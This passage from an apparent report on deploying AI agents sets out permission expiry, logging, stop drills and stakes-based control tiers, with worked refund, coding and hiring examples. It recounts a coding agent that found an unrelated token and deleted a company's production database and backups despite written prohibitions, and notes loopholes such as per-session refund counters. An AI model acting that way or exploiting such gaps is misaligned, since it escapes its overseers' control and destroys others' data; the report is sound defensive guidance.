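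Failed tests also give less assurance when an agent keeps its progress between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task. In one example, the task has four steps and the agent has failed ten tests of each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task within 169 further attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. An agent that saves notes between sessions may be closer to the second case.

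### What to log and watch

The evidence for widening or withdrawing an agent's permissions comes mostly from logs. The Five Eyes agencies recommend recording tool calls, the information the agent retrieved, its decisions and every change to its identity or privileges. They also advise comparing the agent's reports with the system's own logs. These logs are large and repetitive, as the agencies concede, so somebody has to choose a few figures to watch, such as the number of blocked calls, the first use of any tool, the amount spent each day and the number of actions people later had to undo.

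Decisions about promotion should also consider how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, both of which IMDA recommends tracking. If the clerks' median approval time falls from two minutes to four seconds, the quick approvals shouldn't count towards promotion.

Weber and Taneja suggest that the company periodically plant an error to see whether the reviewer catches it. The software must block the planted action even if the reviewer approves it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising an agent on programming tasks, separates how careful reviewers feel, what they do to check the work, and whether they find and fix a planted defect. Only the last shows directly that the review worked. But a small number of checks proves little here too, since a clerk who catches 20 planted errors out of 20 could still be missing up to 14 per cent of errors.

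Blocked actions are also ambiguous. Gusto found that about 10 per cent of its session transcripts included a denial by auto mode, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure could equally mean that agents often attempt things they shouldn't, or that the classifier blocks legitimate commands. Someone has to read a sample of the denials to find out which. If most were justified, the agent isn't ready for the next stage, even if the classifier worked well.

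### How access piles up

Access tends to accumulate because people notice a missing permission immediately but rarely notice an extra one. The procurement agent might get permission to edit supplier records during a one-week data migration, a larger payment limit while the finance manager is on holiday, and access to a second mailbox when two teams merge. Each grant had a reason, but nobody is responsible for removing it when that reason ends. A year later, the agent can change a supplier's bank details and then pay that supplier, a combination that nobody approved.

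Cached permission decisions cause the same problem on a shorter timescale. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. After an attacker compromises its scheduling tool, the agent keeps relying on the results of that check and calls account-management functions that should require a new check each time.

An expiry date makes removal the default. The migration permission would end after a week unless its owner renewed it. Short-lived credentials aren't enough by themselves, because an agent with a standing right to request them can keep getting new ones. That right also needs an end date, which the agent must not be able to extend. The agencies want agents barred from changing their own privileges, and they want any access that one agent passes to another to have an expiry timer and a record of who granted it. Owners may renew permissions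 with little thought, just as they approve prompts, so the renewal form should show when the agent last used each one.

Periodic reviews catch unneeded permissions that expiry dates miss. For example, the owner could compare the agent's permissions with its logs every three months and remove any it hasn't used. If some are needed only at the end of the financial year, the owner can grant them again then. Even a recently used permission may be unnecessary, because agents sometimes choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. The agencies also recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any that aren't on it. This would catch an agent that kept running after its owner left the company.

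### Testing the stop procedure

If something goes wrong, closing the agent's window may not stop it. Its sub-agents may still be running, other services may hold scheduled jobs, and approved payments may be waiting in a queue. A stop procedure for the procurement agent would have to:

1. block new tool calls from the agent and its sub-agents;
2. revoke their credentials at each service;
3. cancel queued and scheduled actions;
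4. save the logs and the agent's memory for the investigation;
5. list what the agent has already done, so that people can reverse what they can.

The agencies advise organisations to develop and test such procedures before they need them. A drill can use a test payment and have someone who didn't build the agent follow the written instructions. The company should time how long it takes for the last action to stop, because the agent can do further damage until then. An agent that takes 500 actions in a four-hour afternoon takes about 30 more during a 15-minute delay. The drill may also reveal that a service keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires, or that the only person who can revoke it is on leave. The company should fix these problems and repeat the drill before it lets the agent pay anyone without approval.

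## Setting the controls for three deployments

A deployer that has worked out permissions, isolation and review for one agent can reuse most of those settings for other agents with similar stakes. A control tier is a set of these settings assigned to one level of stakes. With tiers, a team doesn't have to debate every setting for every new agent, and an auditor can compare a written list of settings with what the agent can actually do.

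### Amazon's four scopes

In November 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published a widely used scheme called *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. It sorts agents into four "scopes" by their agency (roughly, what they have the privileges to do) and their autonomy. AWS explains the scopes with an agent that arranges meetings.

| Scope | What the meeting agent does | Some of the controls AWS attaches |
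|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting | Read-only access, input checks at each step, fixed time limits |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user approves | Strong login for approvers, signed approvals that expire |
| 3. Supervised agency | Books the best time itself when the user asks for a meeting | Limits set before the run, live monitoring, an automatic kill switch |
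| 4. Full agency | Reads meeting summaries and books follow-ups nobody asked it for | Anomaly detection, automatic containment, a human override the agent can't tamper with |

The full matrix lists controls in six areas: identity, data and memory, logging, safeguards on the agent and its model, limits on its actions, and how it coordinates tools. In the higher scopes, people approve fewer actions, but AWS expects them to spend much more effort auditing the agent and checking that its controls work. AWS also recommends that systems automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when it behaves abnormally, for example by requiring approvals again, so that work can continue while somebody investigates.

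AWS describes the matrix as a way to match the rigour of controls to a system's autonomy, so it doesn't measure stakes. The meeting agent reaches scope 4, although its worst mistake is probably an unwanted meeting that someone can cancel. An agent that ranks job applicants may keep somebody from getting a job, but it stays in scope 1 because it makes no changes itself. Agency and autonomy also rise together through the four scopes, so an agent that has wide powers but needs approval for every action doesn't clearly fit any of them.

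A deployer can still use the matrix as a checklist of what an approval process or an unattended agent needs. The controls for scope 4 include limits that adjust themselves. These limits are safe only if they can tighten without a person's approval but need that approval to loosen.

### Tiers based on stakes

The tiers below are an illustration, not a published standard, and nobody has tested them as a set. The rating in the left-hand column is for the worst action the agent can take.

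| Stakes | Permissions | Isolation | Review | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: limited harm that someone can undo | One project or data source, no secrets | Process-level sandbox, or a container if the agent reads strangers' text | Actions run freely inside the sandbox; automatic review for anything outside it | Tool calls, with a monthly sample |
| Moderate: serious harm, or harm that is hard to undo | The agent's own identity; tools with limits on each call and on totals | Container, or a microVM if the agent reads strangers' text; listed network destinations only | Automatic review for most changes; a person decides above the limits | Calls, arguments, results and the person who asked; alerts and a weekly sample |
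| High: severe harm, or serious harm nobody can undo | Read-only; write access for one task, with an expiry time | MicroVM, or a separate machine and accounts; copies of data where possible | A person decides each consequential action, and two people decide a ruinous one | All of the above, in a store the agent can't change; someone checks every consequential action |

A deployer should start from the row that matches the rating, depart from it only where a control wouldn't reduce the harm, and write down the reason for any departure.

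Logging is likely to need the most work. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scored agents on how well their records would let someone reconstruct an incident. Coding agents had the highest average, at only 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents had the lowest, at 21.0.

### A coding agent without production credentials

Suppose a small software company lets an agent work in one private repository. The agent can edit code, run tests on invented data and propose changes, but it has no production credentials. The stakes of its edits are low because version control preserves the old code. A leak of the code would be a moderate risk because nobody could undo it, so the deployment as a whole rates moderate.

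The company runs the agent in a container that can reach only its repository and its package store. The agent can push code to its own branches but not to the main one. Edits and tests run without approval, an automatic reviewer handles requests to reach anything else, and a programmer reads the finished change before merging it.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise treats a coding agent's commits as reversible, unlike commands to an industrial chemical process. Commits are reversible only if the agent can't rewrite the repository's history and a commit doesn't automatically release new software to customers. Tencent, whose coding agent CodeBuddy is one of IMDA's case studies, recommends looser settings for routine edits in prototype repositories without production credentials, and stricter ones where a project has access to secrets or deployment systems. Even after the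 user has approved a command that downloads a page of documentation, CodeBuddy can stop a later version that also writes an unexpected file and ask for approval again.

The company should check that the agent can't reach production. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an unrelated token that gave it full control through the interface of Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, then deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

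PocketOS had relied partly on written instructions. These prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (Information Age). A rating based on the access PocketOS had meant to give the agent would have been too low. Before launch, someone at the software company should search the agent's container for keys and tokens, then try to connect to production from inside it.

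### A customer-service agent that issues refunds

The second agent answers an online shop's customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Everyone who writes to it is a stranger, and some will want money the shop doesn't owe them, so the shop should expect attempts to mislead the agent.

The shop can calculate the worst financial loss from the agent's limits. Let *c* be the largest single refund, *r* the number of refunds the agent can issue in an hour, and *t* the hours between the first bad refund and the moment somebody stops the agent. With a €50 cap, 40 refunds an hour and two hours to detection, the worst loss is

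$$L = c \times r \times t = 50 \times 40 \times 2 = \text{€}4{,}000$$

The table shows how the loss changes with each limit.

| Change | Cap | Refunds an hour | Hours | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €50 | 40 | 2 | €4,000 |
| Lower cap | €25 | 40 | 2 | €2,000 |
| Lower hourly limit | €50 | 10 | 2 | €1,000 |
| Faster detection | €50 | 40 | 0.5 | €1,000 |
| All three | €25 | 10 | 0.5 | €125 |
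| Nobody watching from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday | €50 | 40 | 64 | €128,000 |

The best limit to tighten is the one that interferes least with ordinary work. If the agent rarely issues more than 15 refunds an hour, the shop can cut the hourly limit from 40 to 20 and halve the loss with almost no effect on ordinary work. A €25 cap also halves the loss, but an employee would then have to handle every refund between €25 and €50. Faster detection doesn't delay customers, but it requires someone on duty or software that stops the agent automatically. A daily limit of €1,500 would help most at weekends, when it would reduce the worst loss from €128,000 to €6,000, because the 64 hours fall on four calendar days and each day has its own allowance.

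The calculation is correct only if software outside the model enforces the limits and counts refunds properly. AWS gives an example rule that lets an agent issue refunds of less than $500. With the shop's hourly limit and detection time, that cap would allow a loss of almost $40,000. This type of rule can use only the details of the current call (AWS), so it can cap each refund but can't count earlier ones.

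AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes rules that do count earlier calls and add up their amounts, but only within one session. AWS warns that a caller who controls the session can reset the count by starting a new one. In customer service, each chat is likely to be a separate session with its own allowance, so the shop could lose €40,000 across ten simultaneous chats. The shop should therefore enforce its limits in the payment service, which handles every refund.

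A counter that resets on the hour is also too loose. The agent could issue 40 refunds just before 11 o'clock, 40 more before noon and another 40 just after, for a loss of €6,000 in little more than an hour. A rolling limit, which counts refunds over the previous 60 minutes, prevents this. The shop also needs a limit per order, or the agent could pay out €200 as four refunds of €50.

A loss of €4,000 would be moderate for most online shops, though a sole trader might rate it high. The refund tool should work only for orders that belong to the logged-in customer, and pay only to the original payment method. Refunds within the limits can run without approval, and an employee decides on larger ones. The container or microVM listed in the table adds little protection if the agent runs no code. Each chat should still have its own memory so that one customer's details can't appear in another's conversation.

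The calculation leaves out the risk of leaking customers' order histories, which needs its own rating. It also leaves out the harm to customers whose valid requests the agent refuses. The shop should log refusals as well as payments and give customers a way to reach a person.

### An agent that screens job applications

The third agent reads applications and ranks the candidates for a recruiter. It can't contact anyone or change any records. The deployment still rates as high-stakes because it can harm applicants, and EU law treats it as high-risk whatever access the agent has. Nannini and colleagues also list Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

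Assessing each application in a fresh session prevents hidden text in one CV from lowering another candidate's score. Tightening permissions wouldn't help much because the agent already has few, and running it on a separate machine wouldn't make an unfair ranking fairer. If the employer later wants the agent to write rejection emails, the agent should save them as drafts.

Human review therefore has to be the main control. At X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, people make the decisions at shortlisting and final selection. They see each candidate's score and the reasons for the ranking, and X0PA trains them to recognise situations its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths.

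Human shortlisting gives limited protection if the recruiter reads only the top of the list. Suppose 500 people apply and the recruiter reads the 20 whom the agent ranked highest. The agent has effectively rejected the other 480. The recruiter could check a random 30 of these without seeing their scores. But even if all 30 rejections look right, the calculation for clean records shows that up to about 9 per cent of the 480, or roughly 45 people, could still have been wrongly rejected. The employer may need a larger sample, or a simpler first filter whose criteria a person can check.

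The log should record each score, the criteria, the model version and the recruiter's decision. With these records, the employer can explain a rejection and check whether the agent ranks some groups of applicants lower without good reason.

### The coding agent gets a production password

Now suppose the software company gives its coding agent the password to the production database so that the agent can investigate a fault that appears only in real data. The model, instructions and repository stay the same, but the agent could now copy or destroy every customer's records, whereas before the worst it could do was leak the code. The deployment therefore moves from moderate to high stakes, and most of its settings have to change.

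| Setting | Without the password | With the password |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Edits on its own branches, invented test data | A separate read-only database account for the tables it needs; write access only for an approved repair |
| Isolation | Container that can reach the repository and package store | MicroVM with no other outward connection during database work; a proxy holds the password |
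| Review | A programmer reads the finished change | An engineer also approves the plan and each command that changes live data |
| Logging | Commands and tool calls | The database also records every query, where the agent can't edit the record |
| Undoing mistakes | Version control | Tested backups that the agent's account can't delete |

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. It also recommends a limit on permissions that applies even if someone changes the agent's own policy.

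The company also has to look for old allow rules. A rule that lets the agent run any Python command does little harm in a container with nothing valuable in it. Once the container connects to a live database, the same rule could let the agent change records without a permission prompt, so the company should delete the rule before connecting the database.

Someone should also test that the company can undo a deletion made the way the agent would make it. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on its website, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same 48-hour delay to the interface, according to Tom's Hardware.

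The easiest option may be to withhold the password. If investigating the fault takes only a few queries, an engineer can run them and give the agent the results with customers' details masked, so the agent keeps its old tier.

### One tier per deployment or one per action

With the password, the agent might take 500 actions in an afternoon, five of them on the live database. If the company puts the whole deployment in one tier and requires approval for every action, an engineer who spends eight seconds on each needs 67 minutes. If only the five database actions need approval, the engineer needs 40 seconds and is more likely to read them.

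*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) recommends one tier for the whole agent. It scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as data sensitivity and reversibility, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers. A coding assistant that edits files with approval is in Tier 2, while one connected to production is in Tier 3. A single tier is easy to audit because there is one label and one list of controls to check.

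The scheme's designers acknowledge that it may be too restrictive and could discourage useful tools. They defend it with the reasoning behind the high-water mark, which is that low-risk properties shouldn't offset a high-risk one. This is a good reason not to average the scores, but it doesn't follow that every action needs the strictest controls. The shop's refund agent would probably be in Tier 3 because it can complete transactions. Tier 3 controls include outside validation and possibly board approval, which is a lot of procedure when the worst loss is €4,000.

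A single label can also be wrong. Under ARC, agents with full authority to carry out transactions score 3, and those that only read or advise score 1. Yet the example agent for purchases and payments scores 1 on this dimension and is placed in Tier 2. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had Tier 2 controls would miss the scoring mistake.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) instead sets tiers by action and environment for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. An agent can read and propose changes anywhere without approval. It can make changes freely in development, but has to notify people in staging and get approval in production. Deletions need approval in development and staging and are blocked in production. An approval covers only the exact call the person saw, and it expires if unused.

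This fits the work much better, but somebody has to write and check many more rules. Twenty tools in three environments need 60 decisions. Podala Narasimha lists policy drift, where rules in different places stop agreeing, as one of the remaining risks, and the paper's sample policy contains an example. The tiers allow an agent to restart a service in development without approval, but the policy's only restart rule covers production, so it would refuse restarts in development by default. The paper offers its policies as illustrations and reports no measurements of how well they work.

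Software can find some of these errors. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS's tool checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A person still has to decide whether the refund cap should be €50 or €500.

A deployer can combine the two approaches. The agent's sandbox and log cover the whole session, so the simplest choice is to set them once, for the worst action available to the agent. The deployer can easily vary permissions and review by action, with the strictest review for any action nobody has classified, but should still check the deployment as a whole for dangerous combinations.

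The software company could instead split the agent in two, giving the database password to a small second agent that only answers questions about live data and leaving the coding agent in its original tier. Each agent then has a simple label. The split fails if the coding agent can get the second agent to run arbitrary queries, so the second agent should accept only a few fixed types of question.

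### Signs that a setting is wrong

Constant prompts usually mean that routine actions have nowhere safe to run. The deployer should find out which actions cause most of the prompts, then move those actions into a sandbox or write a narrow rule for them. In another of IMDA's case studies, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, let developers choose a sandbox in which coding agents could run some commands without asking each time.

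Frequent bypassing is more serious because the written tier no longer describes how the agent runs. People may bypass a control because it is awkward to use. GovTech, for example, stopped requiring complicated containers for connecting agents to approved outside tools so that its approved route would be easier to use. People may also bypass a control because the agent is doing work its tier was not meant to cover, in which case the deployment needs a new rating. AWS warns against widening permissions after every access error without checking whether the agent should have been trying that action.

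Unused access is easier to find, because regularly comparing permissions with logs reveals it. AWS offers a tool that writes a narrower policy from records of what the agent has used. Someone should read that policy before applying it, because an agent that habitually picks an administrator's tool will make that tool look necessary.

A block may never fire because the agent never attempts the forbidden action, or because the block doesn't work. One of Podala Narasimha's sample rules is meant to stop agents from shutting down every copy of a service, but it applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the system. In the paper's design, a tool server carries out the shutdown using an account in another section. The design calls for rules that cover both kinds of account, but a company that copied the sample unchanged would have a block that never fired in normal operation.

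The opposite pattern, a sudden rise in refusals, may mean that an attack is under way.

IMDA advises deployers to attempt forbidden actions before launch and confirm that the controls stop them. For the refund agent, a tester could use a test account to request a €51 refund, and then a forty-first refund within an hour. The tester should make the last request in a new chat, because a counter that works only within one session would otherwise pass.
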